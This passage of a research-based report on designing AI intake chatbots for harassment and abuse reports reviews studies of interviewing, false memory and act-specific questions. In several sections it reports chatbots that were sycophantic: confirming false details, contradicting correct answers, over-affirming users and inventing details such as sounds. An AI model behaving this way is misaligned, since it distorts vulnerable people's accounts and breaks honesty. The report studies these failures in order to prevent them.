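| Single open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AI CI | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The AI CI's lead in correct details overall was statistically significant only against the single open question. Minhas and colleagues report that it drew about four more correct details than the other tools, but its lead over the questionnaire was little more than one. It was clearly better at drawing out extra description, getting at least twice as much as any other tool. One would expect this if cued invitations work, because they ask people to expand on what they have already mentioned. The questionnaire, the closest of the four to an ordinary web form, produced the most mistakes. Many of these were details people had invented, although the numbers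 were small.

The study has two weaknesses that matter for intake. A company paid for it on behalf of Spot, the workplace chatbot that one of the researchers co-created, though the researchers declared this and registered their plans in advance. They also excluded 33 people who had misunderstood the task or answered the first question with only one sentence. A real intake system can't exclude anyone, and a person whose whole opening message is "my boss is being weird with me" needs good follow-up questions more than most.

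A chatbot can also help just by asking for an account soon after the event. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Soon afterwards, a third of them gave a first account in person, a third typed one to a scripted chatbot called ChatCharlie, and the rest gave none. In the full interview a week later, the ChatCharlie group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, the in-person group 52.5, and the group with no first account 38.2. The chatbot and in-person groups did not differ significantly, but both did clearly better than the group with no first account.

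ChatCharlie's script mixed open invitations with closed and forced-choice questions, so the result is better evidence for taking a first account promptly than for any particular order of questions. In the interview a week later, the ChatCharlie group made more errors in response to specific questions than the group who had first spoken to a person. The paper contradicts itself on invented details. According to its text, both groups who gave a first account invented fewer details than the group who gave none, but in its table of averages the group who gave none invented the fewest. Overall accuracy was slightly higher after either kind of first account (89 to 90 per cent) than without one (85 per cent).

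Neither chatbot needed a modern language model. The AI CI followed a decision tree, and its follow-ups contained only fixed wording and the person's own words. Its designers admit that it could choose a silly keyword and ask an awkward question, but it had little opportunity to introduce a false detail.

### Language models that write their own questions

Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, interview children about videos and told it to try always to use open questions. By their coding, it asked only one open question across 40 interviews, and 63 per cent of its questions were closed. Untrained students with almost the same instructions asked 27 open questions, but nearly as large a share of their questions was closed. The model asked 11 questions per child to the students' 23, yet it drew about as many different correct details and fewer false ones. It may look more efficient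 partly because it tended to stop soon after the child had said something about the video, and the first few questions probably bring out whatever is easiest to remember. Both groups of children reported only about a tenth of what the videos contained.

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares models and people on two tasks, with nearly opposite results. The first task used 100 short excerpts from interviews about suspected abuse and asked for the next question. Invitations made up 67.8 per cent of GPT-4's questions and 5.4 per cent of the psychologists', while option-posing questions made up 3.7 per cent and 31.4 per cent.

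Much of the gap comes from the instructions. Invitations made up 67.8 per cent of GPT-4's questions when it used a prompt that the researchers had rewritten for language models, with less explanation and more examples. When it worked from the same instructions as the humans, only 10.2 per cent of its questions were invitations, and a third were option-posing. The humans never saw the rewritten prompt and couldn't look back at their own instructions. The psychologists also had no specific training in investigative interviewing, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts.

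The researchers used GPT-4 itself to sort the questions into types, and a keyword rule to catch option-posing questions it had missed. They left suggestive questions out of the analysis, because recognising one often requires more context than the question provides. For example, "Tell me about the time he hurt you" would look like an invitation even if the child had never mentioned being hurt.

In the second task, GPT-4 Turbo interviewed simulated children, or avatars, in Japanese for about ten minutes each. It asked an average of 8.7 recommended and 17.7 non-recommended questions per interview. Psychologists and police officers who had already practised on avatars and received feedback asked 18.8 recommended and 6.8 non-recommended questions. Professionals without feedback averaged 14.5 non-recommended questions, which was not significantly different from the model's average.

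Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Human operators classified the humans' questions, while an algorithm classified the model's. When people rechecked a fifth of the algorithm's decisions, they agreed with 76.5 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Järvilehto and colleagues call this moderate and note that human coders have agreed with one another at similar rates. But the classification also determined how the avatar replied, so a misclassified question could deprive the model of an answer as well as lower its score. Questions that began by repeating the child's words often counted as too long, although repetition can help a real child if the interviewer does it well.

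The transcripts are more convincing than the scores. When one avatar said it loved anime, the model ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. When an avatar answered "I don't know", the model said the avatar didn't have to talk, then changed the subject or let the interview end. The model obtained an average of 1.6 of the nine correct details, compared with 5.4 for the professionals with feedback. It also drew very few wrong details, probably because most of its interviews never reached the suspected abuse.

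In the excerpt task, the model only had to add one sentence to a conversation that a human interviewer had already kept on topic. In a ten-minute conversation, it had to stay on topic itself while the child kept changing the subject. Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful assistants teaches them to follow the user's lead, whereas an investigative interviewer sometimes has to persist. Following the person's lead is partly desirable at intake, since someone who says "I don't know" about an assault should be able to leave it there. Adults who have chosen to make a report are also less likely than a child to change the subject. But they may still drift, and a system that drifts with them will end the conversation without an account of why they came.

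Järvilehto and colleagues first gave GPT-4 detailed prompts full of guidelines and protocols, and it responded with long, complicated questions in several parts. A statement of purpose with four short rules worked better. This is a practical observation, not a measured effect, because it comes from brief trials that one of the researchers ran with scripted replies. Newer models may cope better with long prompts, but the result is still a good reason not to paste a whole interviewing manual into a prompt and assume that the model will follow it.

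All of these models are several generations old, but two papers from 2026 provide somewhat more recent evidence. Zhang and colleagues told a voice version of GPT-4o from June 2025 to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 per cent of the turns in which it asked anything contained two or more questions. The students often answered the first and ignored the rest. The model used only 21 of its 428 turns to ask for an example or more detail about something the student had said. The researchers deliberately kept the prompt simple and regard the percentages as a snapshot of one model.

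*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) compared language models with trained interviewers. The models asked fewer questions and fewer open ones. Per question, they drew more correct details but also more errors about the central details of the event. This combination is worrying for intake because where a report goes tends to depend on the central details. The models did better at building rapport. Children who had first answered a model's getting-acquainted questions later recalled the event more accurately.

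Current models may not make these mistakes at the same rates, but a developer can test any model for each of them: asking several questions at once, following up too little, drifting off the subject and stopping early. A cautious design would also leave the model less to decide. Ordinary code would fix the order of the steps and keep a list of what the person had raised, and the model would only choose which of the person's phrases to quote next. A second check could hold back any draft that contained two questions or a detail the person hadn't given. Szojka (2025) reports in *Automated Question Type Coding Of Forensic Interviews And Trial Testimony* that a model can already sort the main question types reliably. The evidence for this design is indirect. Scripted chatbots did well with adults, and free-running models did less well, but mostly with children, so the results are not directly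 comparable.

### Six follow-up questions for the employee

Here are three follow-up questions to the supervisor message that would help, then three that would do damage.

"You said he keeps changing your shifts since you said no to driving home with him. Tell me more about that." This cued invitation keeps the word "since", which links the shift changes to the refusal. If the system asked about the shifts and the drive separately, it might get two good answers but lose the connection between them.

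The AI can ask the employee, "You said it started in March, maybe before. What started then?" In the employee's message, "it" could mean the shift changes, the bad nights or the trouble with the supervisor in general. A form with a start date would attach March to one of these without anyone noticing. This directive question lets the employee say which one they meant, and it keeps their doubt about the date.

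"Does your chest feel tight now?" is a good option-posing question, and it is too urgent to leave until the end.

"Is he changing your shifts to punish you for saying no?" suggests a motive that the employee hasn't mentioned and makes it easy to agree, though a caseworker may want to know the answer. If the employee says yes, nobody will be able to tell whether they thought so before. "Why do you think he is doing it?" would be a little better, but the employee would still have to guess the supervisor's reasons. An investigator will learn more from the rota and a fuller account of the refusal.

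"How often does he ask you to drive home with him, what does he say, and has anyone else heard him?" is three questions in one, and the employee will probably answer whichever is easiest. "How often" also implies that the supervisor has asked repeatedly, when the employee has mentioned only one refusal.

Asking "You said you haven't been sleeping. What do you usually do before bed?" takes the conversation away from the supervisor and towards advice about screens and caffeine. The question would still score well in most of the studies above, because it is short and open and uses the employee's own words. But the employee brought up sleep as part of what has been happening since the refusal. A better reply would keep sleep in that context by saying, "You said you haven't been sleeping. Tell me more about that."

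### Stopping while some fields are empty

A form is finished when its fields are full, and a chatbot built around a form will tend to go on asking until they are. GPT-3.5 had the opposite fault in the experiment by Sun and colleagues and stopped while the children probably had more to tell. An intake system needs a rule that guards against both:

The AI should stop asking questions as soon as the person wants to stop. Otherwise, it should stop once it has invited them once to say more about each thing they raised, and filling in any remaining empty field would not change what happens before a caseworker reads the report.

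The first sentence takes priority over the second, even if that leaves the record nearly useless. The system must invite the person once to say more about each thing they mentioned, which prevents it from stopping at the first plausible summary. The employee would get a chance to say more about the shifts, the refused drive, the sleep and the tight chest, and could decline to discuss any of them. Before closing, the system should ask "What else, if anything, would you like to add?", because the person may have been waiting to be asked about something it hasn't raised.

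The last condition is that the system doesn't have to fill every field. For the employee, it has to establish only how urgent the matter is and who can safely receive the report. It can leave the fields for witnesses, the exact date and the supervisor's exact words empty. When a missing detail matters, the system should ask for it once. People who are asked again take it to mean that their first answer was wrong, and some will replace it with one that looks better.

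Caseworkers may object to this approach because it leaves them with incomplete records and more telephone calls, and some people won't pick up. For most reports, though, a call from someone who has read the account is a better way to fill the gaps than ten more questions from software. But if the person says they can't be contacted again, perhaps because a partner checks their phone, the system should offer to take more detail while they are there.

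The schema has to allow blanks and approximate answers. A blank can mean that the system never asked, that the person didn't know, or that they preferred not to say, and the record should show which. A compulsory field is worse than a blank, because a form that won't go through without a start date will turn "March, maybe before" into 1 March.

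## How a chatbot's words can change what a person remembers

An intake chatbot that asks careful questions can still lead people with its replies. It usually comments on each answer before asking the next question, and the comment may contain a detail, motive or verdict that the person didn't supply. If the employee with the changing shifts reads "It must be upsetting that he keeps pressuring you", they may later remember pressure as part of what happened, even though the word "pressuring" came from the chatbot.

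### How a new detail gets into an old memory

This is the misinformation effect, which psychologists have studied for half a century. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer. They showed people films of car accidents, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. People who heard "smashed" gave higher speeds. A week later, they were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none and the question hadn't mentioned any.

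People often remember a detail without remembering where they got it. Someone who reads about a gun in a question may later picture a gun and mistake that image for a memory of the event. People are less likely to notice that a detail conflicts with their memory once the memory has faded, so false information does more damage after a long delay. Repetition also strengthens the effect. In one experiment reviewed by Loftus and colleagues, people who encountered a false detail three times during questioning were more likely to accept it than people who encountered it once.

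A talkative chatbot makes it easier for a person's memory of an event to change. People may use it months after the event, and it tends to restate what they have told it in slightly different words. If it also agrees with them, they may treat its agreement as independent confirmation of their account.

Nobody's memory seems to be immune to misinformation. Even people who recall their own past in extraordinary detail accepted it as readily as anyone else. People who were drunk or short of sleep during an event tend to be more open to false details afterwards, and soldiers were vulnerable to them too after a harsh mock interrogation. Many people who report violence will have been drunk, short of sleep or under similar stress when it happened.

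Researchers disagree about whether suggestion can create a memory of a whole event. In a 1995 study, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell got about a quarter of participants to remember all or part of an invented childhood episode of being lost in a shopping mall. Andrews and Brewin re-examined the reports from a later replication and concluded that many could consist of real memories. Defenders of the research answer that false memories usually contain fragments of real ones. An article on the critics' side, *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), points out that lawyers use the idea of false memories to discredit plaintiffs, and that Harvey Weinstein's lawyers used it against several women.

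An intake system can do harm by changing a single detail in a person's memory, and that is much less disputed. The research on details is a reason to keep the chatbot's words out of people's accounts of abuse, partly because a lawyer who finds a leading reply in the transcript can use it against someone who is telling the truth. The research gives no reason to disbelieve people who report abuse.

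### A chatbot that confirmed false details

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran the first test with a language model as interviewer, in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes, and divided them into four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions at this stage. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, one in an online survey, one from a scripted chatbot, and one from a chatbot running GPT-4 that also commented on their answers.

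Five of the questions contained a false assumption. One was about a security camera at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car", when the robbers had arrived on foot. After another short break, everyone took a memory test that covered the five false details, among other things. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory each time someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five. They repeated the test a week later. The table shows false memories as a share of the number possible.

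| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, people questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The extra false memories came from the chatbot's comments. The chat format doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, typing an early account to a scripted chatbot helped later recall.

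When one participant accepted the false premise of the question about the camera, the GPT-4 chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct." It then repeated the detail, suggested that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention. The experiment can't separate the effects of confirming, repeating, elaborating and praising, because the chatbot did all four together.

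Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much, but this explains only part of what happened, because their chatbot also contradicted people who were right. One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot answered that this "does not coincide with the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, so they had some reason to trust its records. An employer's intake system has similar authority, since people may assume it can see the rota or earlier complaints.

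A week later, the people who had used the GPT-4 chatbot still had their false memories, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. But the control group's false memories had nearly doubled, so the chatbot group now had less than twice as many, down from over three times as many. The first memory test may have caused some of the control group's increase, because in it the control group was asked about a tattoo and other things that weren't in the film.

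The researchers wrote the false questions themselves and told GPT-4 to confirm the false answers. The experiment therefore shows the added effect of confirming and elaborating on a false detail already in the conversation, not how often an ordinary chatbot would introduce one.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, did not use misleading questions. In it, 180 people read a news-style article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read an AI summary of the article, and others discussed it with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and chatbots were honest, and the other half mixed false points with true ones. A fifth group had neither a summary nor a chatbot. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones.

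They were also less confident about what they had remembered correctly, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026). This had not happened in the robbery study. It would matter at intake, where a person who doubts the true parts of an account may withdraw it. But each group had only 36 people, they were recalling an article they had just read, and the researchers had again told the chatbot to mislead them.

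In that study, the harm from the misleading summary was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports a newer experiment, from Georgetown and the University of Washington, in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84 per cent to 45 per cent. A system that pauses halfway to sum up what it has heard could therefore do as much harm as one that comments on each answer.

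### What chatbots do without instructions to mislead

Language models agree with people a great deal by default. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that on average they affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. These models are out of date, so a developer would need to measure the current rate. But like those models, an intake system gets only one side of a dispute.

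In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right". The experiment measured judgement, not memory, but the two are hard to separate in a complaint. An employee who has become more certain that the supervisor is spiteful will probably describe the same shift changes differently to a caseworker.

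*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second video of a confusing robbery, then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the default GPT-4, and the other 15 used GPT-4 with an eyewitness protocol that called for open follow-up questions and no leading ones. An hour later, the groups scored almost identically on 50 factual questions, with averages of 24.23 and 24.20. The default group judged the intruder more harshly. In the guided group only, people who felt they had a clear picture of the event tended to remember more of it.

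With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference in recall. The harsher judgement was the only significant difference among four measures of how people interpreted the robbery, and it only just reached significance, so it could well be due to chance. Everyone used GPT-4, so the scores can't show whether either version was better or worse than no help.

The interviews with participants are more useful. The default GPT-4 asked one participant whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout. Nobody had told it to suggest an accomplice, and the participant found the question helpful. GPT-4 also added sounds to a silent film. Participants noticed the added sounds but were less sure about mistakes in the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and usually blamed their own memory.

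One person in the guided group assumed their account was right because GPT "didn't say I was wrong". Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. An intake system therefore can't avoid influencing people just by not commenting on the facts; it also has to make clear that it doesn't know what happened.

Milne and May describe ongoing research in which sycophantic systems that validated and elaborated on accounts, instead of just receiving them, significantly reduced the accuracy of recall and increased errors. Intake designers must choose between these same two ways of responding. But Milne and May give no figures or number of participants, so for now their statement adds little to the evidence from Chan and colleagues.

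### What a reply can safely contain

A reply should acknowledge the person and the effort it took to give their account, without confirming facts, supplying motives, naming the offence or praising particular details. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study that similarly distinguishes a validating manner from changing an opinion to match the user's. The study also counts too many compliments as sycophancy, so the acknowledgement should be brief.

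Here are some replies to the supervisor message that break these rules, with safer ones beside them.

| Reply to avoid | What is wrong with it | Safer reply |
|---|---|---|
| "He shouldn't be changing your shifts like that." | It confirms that the supervisor is changing the shifts and that this is wrong. | "Thank you for writing this down. That can be hard to do." |
| "It sounds as if he is getting back at you for rejecting him." | It supplies a motive, and "rejecting" turns a refused lift into a refused advance. | "You said no to driving home with him. What happened after that?" |
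| "What you are describing is harassment." | It names an offence when the employee had doubted the word. | "You don't have to decide what to call this. A caseworker will read it in your own words." |
| "It's really useful that you remember it began in March." | It praises the date and drops "maybe before". | "Thank you. The report will keep your words, 'I think it started in March, maybe before.'" |
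| "No wonder you feel anxious around him." | It replaces a tight chest with anxiety and makes the supervisor the cause. | "You said your chest goes tight when you see his car. Does it feel tight now?" |

Reassurance can sway a person's account as much as sympathy can. "I'm sure he didn't mean anything by it" supplies an innocent motive, and "You're right, that isn't harassment" turns a tentative remark into a conclusion. A designer who worries only about exaggerated complaints will miss these replies, which could easily persuade someone to drop a serious complaint.

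The system also needs to be equally warm when it thanks people. If it responds warmly to the tight chest but answers the details of the rota with "OK", people will learn which details are welcome. Loftus makes the general point in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

Since people may still take a plain "thank you" as agreement, the system needs to tell them early, "This system can't check what happened. Its replies don't mean a detail is right or wrong." Loftus and colleagues report that warnings given before misinformation can help but tend to wear off. Warnings given afterwards cut the effect of misinformation by nearly half on average, though in some studies they did nothing. Specific warnings work better than general ones, so if the system introduces a detail, it should name that detail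 when correcting it: "An earlier message said he was pressuring you. You hadn't said that, so please ignore it." This repeats the false detail, but a vague apology would leave the person guessing which part was wrong.

### Whether careful replies feel cold

Careful replies may put people off. Someone who has just described the worst night of their life and is told "Thank you. What happened next?" could reasonably close the page. The survivors Mayer and colleagues interviewed wanted acknowledgement and support. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to return to the source. If careful replies drive people away, the institution will receive fewer accounts, even if those it does receive are faithful.

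However, Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, and a careful intake reply does not disapprove of anyone. They also wrote the same kinds of reply in a warm, human style and in a neutral, machine-like one, and found that tone made no significant difference to how far the replies shifted people's judgement. A designer can therefore remove verdicts from the replies without making them less warm. Making the tone neutral would not be enough, because "He is retaliating against you" is just as leading when said neutrally.

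This evidence concerns judgement, but experiments on supportive interviewers suggest the same for children's memory, as long as the support doesn't depend on the answer. Follow-up questions can also feel like attention. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' guided group liked that GPT asked only about things they had already mentioned, and compared the new details to branches growing from a trunk. That participant was describing a film, though, and none of these studies measured how many distressed people stop writing when a chatbot won't take their side.

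The rule about equal warmth needs an exception for distress. If someone writes "I feel sick telling you this", the system should acknowledge it: "You said you feel sick telling me this. You can take a break or stop here." This reply adds nothing to the account of what happened, and no one needs to investigate the person's feelings. The system should reply this way because the person expressed distress, not because the allegation is serious.

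Some people will ask the chatbot whether it believes them. A good reply is "This system can't judge what happened, but that doesn't mean anyone doubts you. A caseworker will read your report and talk to you about it." Changing the subject would feel like a "no", and the chatbot can't meaningfully say "yes" because it can't know what happened. If the person doesn't want to wait for the caseworker, the system should offer a phone call with one straight away.

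## When people do not use the form's words for abuse or a grievance

A serious weakness of open questions like "Tell me what happened" is that people leave out whatever they think doesn't belong in a report. Many don't think of what happened to them as rape, abuse or harassment, so a chatbot that follows up only on what they mention may miss it. Survey researchers ran into this problem decades ago and began asking about acts instead.

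### How many people do not use the word

Psychologists speak of unacknowledged rape when someone describes an event that meets a definition of rape but doesn't call it that. The psychologist Mary Koss, who did much of the early work, reported in 1985 that 41.9 per cent of the 62 women whose experiences met her definition answered "no" to "Have you ever been raped?" In a larger study she and colleagues published in 1988, 73.3 per cent of 468 such women chose a description other than rape, such as a serious miscommunication.

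Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape*, combined these studies with 26 others, covering 5,917 women. On average, 60.4 per cent did not call what had happened to them rape. Figures from individual studies ranged from 27.6 to 88.2 per cent, and the researchers had defined rape in different ways, so the figure at any one institution may be quite different from the average. It is unclear whether a yes-or-no field turns doubt into "no". The lowest figure came from a study that let women answer "maybe", but another study with an "uncertain" option found 57.7 per cent.

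The average was higher among college students (62.7 per cent) than among other women (50 per cent). Wilson and Miller suggest that the students' experiences were more recent, and that some women only start using the word later. If so, an intake system that reaches people early, while their memory is fresher, will also reach many who haven't yet decided what to call what happened. The meta-analysis covered only women and only events since age 14, so it can't show how often people fail to recognise bullying or harassment at work.

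### What happens when researchers ask about acts

*The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (Fisher, Cullen and Turner, 2000) provides the best comparison of the two ways of asking. It reports two telephone surveys of American college women from spring 1997, each with more than 4,400 participants. The main survey used act-specific questions, which describe what someone did in plain, even graphic, terms. One was whether anyone had "made you have sexual intercourse by using force or threatening to harm you", followed by a definition of intercourse. The comparison survey used the screening questions from a US government crime survey, which included cues such as "rape, attempted rape, or other types of sexual attack". The table shows the share of women whose answers the researchers classified under each heading, for incidents over about seven months.

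| | Act-specific questions | Crime survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| Attempted rape | 1.1% | 0.18% |
| Threat of rape | 0.3% | 0.07% |

The survey with act-specific questions counted 74 women as victims of completed rape, and the comparison survey counted about seven. Because the second number is so small, the elevenfold difference is only a rough estimate. The surveys also differed in their follow-up questions, and the comparison survey left out a step in which government staff correct the codes against interviewers' notes. Still, the difference is so large that the wording probably explains most of it, as Fisher, Cullen and Turner conclude. They don't know whether act-specific questions would also bring out more reports of other crimes.

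A "yes" to one of these questions led to a detailed set of questions about the incident, and the researchers classified the incident from those answers alone. They also asked each woman whether she considered it a rape. For the 86 incidents they had classified as completed rape, the answer was yes in 46.5 per cent, no in 48.8 per cent, and "don't know" in the rest. Women also considered 42 of the incidents that the researchers had put in other categories to be rape.

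Some scholars argue that if a woman doesn't consider an event rape, researchers who count it as rape may not be measuring rape. Wilson and Miller reply that the event either meets the definition or doesn't, whatever the victim calls it. An intake system can avoid taking sides by recording the act and the person's own word for it separately.

### How an act-specific question differs from a suggestive one

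An act-specific question, such as "Has anyone at work touched you in a way you didn't want?", may supply a detail that the person hasn't given, which is one mark of a suggestive question. It is safer than a suggestive question because it doesn't assume that the act took place, make one answer easier to give, or rely on a guess about this particular person. "Where did he touch you?" is suggestive if nobody has mentioned touching. "Have you been sexually harassed?" leaves the person to work out what harassment means, which act-specific questions are supposed to avoid.

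The system should also explain that everyone who reports a similar problem gets the same question. Otherwise the person may wonder what in their account prompted it and start looking for signs of something they hadn't noticed.

The system should ask these questions after the open and cued invitations, once the person has nothing more to add. By then it has a free account that the questions can't have influenced. If the person answers "yes", the system should follow with another invitation, such as "Tell me about that." As in the survey, nobody should classify the report from the "yes" alone. The record should also show that the subject came up in answer to a question, so that a caseworker doesn't think the person volunteered it.

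An employer can't copy the survey outright. Most of its ten screening questions were sexually explicit, and someone who came to complain about shifts would be right to find them alarming. A mistaken "yes" at intake could also start an investigation, which wasn't a risk in the survey because participants weren't making a complaint against anyone. A workplace system should therefore ask one or two such questions, and only where the answer would change who reads the report or how soon.

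Wilson and Miller encourage clinicians who suspect a history of rape to use a full act-specific questionnaire at intake. Such a questionnaire is better suited to a clinic, where someone is present if the questions cause distress.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

A person may need to do more than find a word before they can complain. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, describe how an experience becomes a legal dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is holding someone else responsible, which turns the harm into a grievance. Claiming is telling that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses, or offers less than the person asked for, there is a dispute.

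One example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the harm when they came to see this as a problem. A worker who held the employer or the manufacturer responsible was blaming, and one who asked for compensation was claiming. For most harmful experiences, this process stops early, before anyone makes a claim.

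An ordinary complaint form assumes that the person has already taken all three steps, as its usual fields show.

| Step | Field on a complaint form | What the employee with the changing shifts has said |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | "Type of complaint" | "It's not really harassment, I suppose" |
| Blaming | "Person responsible" | The supervisor changes the shifts, and has done "since I said no" |
| Claiming | "What outcome do you want?" | Nothing |

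The employee has gone some way towards naming and blaming but hasn't asked for anything. If all three fields are compulsory, the employee has to invent the missing answers or give up. An invented answer can do harm later, because someone who types "I want him moved" just to fill the box has still made a demand, and the supervisor may hear about it.

The "Person responsible" field is hard to fill in for people who partly blame themselves. According to Felstiner and colleagues, such people are less likely to see an experience as harmful, and less likely to complain if they do. An employee who thinks "I should have just accepted the lift" may stop at that field. The form should instead ask "Who was involved?", which the employee can answer without accusing anyone.

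Felstiner and colleagues also warn that if a researcher asks workers about symptoms to find those who are ill without knowing it, the questions are likely to change how the workers see their health, and perhaps the symptoms too. They expect this problem to be worse when the injury is purely psychological, such as a personal slight. A question about specific acts can therefore start the process of naming as well as reveal that it has already happened. That may be good for the person, but it is another reason to get the free account first.

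Their article also criticises reforms that make courts easier to use, because these mostly help people who have already named the harm and blamed someone for it. A faster complaint form similarly saves time for confident complainants but does little for an employee who isn't sure there is anything to complain about.

### When there is no shared word

Sometimes a person can't name an experience because their society has no word for it. People suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice when they lack the concepts to make an important experience understood, partly because others have shut their group out of fields that help form such concepts, such as journalism, politics, law and academia.

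Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant in Cornell University's physics department. In 1974 she left her job because a professor kept touching her, then applied for unemployment benefits. An official asked why she had resigned. The writer Susan Brownmiller, quoted in the University of Canberra publication BroadAgenda, says that a blank on the form had to be filled in and that Wood said her reasons were "personal". The official turned down her claim. She then went to a women's group, which came up with the term "sexual harassment", too late to get her the benefits.

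Clanchy (2026) explains in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* why the words Wood did have were no use to her. A concept fits if the listener is likely to draw the right conclusions from it. Wood could have said that the professor flirted too much or made her uncomfortable, but the official would probably not have concluded that anyone had seriously wronged her. Similarly, "My supervisor keeps changing my shifts" is accurate, but a busy reader will conclude that the problem is the rota.

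Unlike Wood, the employee has the word "harassment" and has used it, if only to back away from it. Unacknowledged rape doesn't always involve a missing concept either. Fisher, Cullen and Turner say victims may be embarrassed, unsure about the law or unwilling to call someone they know a rapist, among other possible reasons, and that researchers have hardly studied which reasons matter most. Of these three, a definition would help only with uncertainty about the law.

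Clanchy is mainly concerned with what he calls hermeneutical gatekeeping, in which an institution gives people something they need only after they have explained themselves in terms it understands. One remedy is to help people meet that demand, for instance by teaching them the right word, but Clanchy argues that institutions should also consider dropping the demand. An intake system can't drop it completely, since a caseworker has to understand something before acting. But it can let the employee speak to a caseworker, or have someone else check the rota, without first ticking "harassment", so that leaving out the word does less harm.

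### What existing tools do

Current tools differ in when they introduce the label. Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, built an agent on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for people whose intimate pictures someone has shared without consent. The agent first introduces itself as a resource for survivors of image-based sexual abuse. It then asks where the person is, where and when the incident happened, and when they discovered it, and requests a short description. It reads back a summary and drafts a report for the police and the online platform.

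In the sample conversation, someone has found their intimate pictures on WhatsApp and suspects a former partner but isn't sure. The description in the draft report mentions this doubt, but the title calls the incident image-based sexual abuse. The draft also refers to the person as the "Promoter of the Legal Action" and includes a demand for legal proceedings against whoever is responsible. Someone who only wanted the pictures taken down would have to notice that demand and delete it, possibly while very distressed.

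Three legal experts tried the agent, but no survivors did. All three strongly agreed that it collected enough information to start the justice process. Their comments were less favourable than their ratings, and one called the guidance on next steps poor. This tested whether lawyers and police find the draft usable, but not whether survivors would recognise their own accounts in it.

Falduti and Radu cite earlier work in which volunteers pretending to report such abuse froze in front of the blank page, which points to a problem with the approach recommended so far. Some people may find "Tell me what happened" just as hard to answer. A few plain questions about time and place could get them started without naming what happened.

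Spot, the workplace chatbot whose follow-up questions Minhas and colleagues tested, comes closer to letting people describe what happened without having to label it. The law firm Seyfarth wrote about it in *AI Joins the #MeToo Movement* (2018), when it had just launched. Spot's site is plainly about harassment and discrimination, but according to its help pages, people who are unsure whether something was really harassment can use Spot if what happened "felt inappropriate". The legal definitions are in a separate handbook. People can skip any question, keep a dated copy of their account, and delete parts before sending it to an employer.

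*The System for Reporting Sexual Harassment Is Broken*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the makers of the chatbot Spot, gives an example of a follow-up question. If someone writes "I was harassed by my boss", Spot asks to hear more about the boss. The question does not build on the word "harassed", though the person in the example had already used it. The experiment by Minhas and colleagues did not test whether people unsure about calling their experience harassment are more willing to report to Spot.

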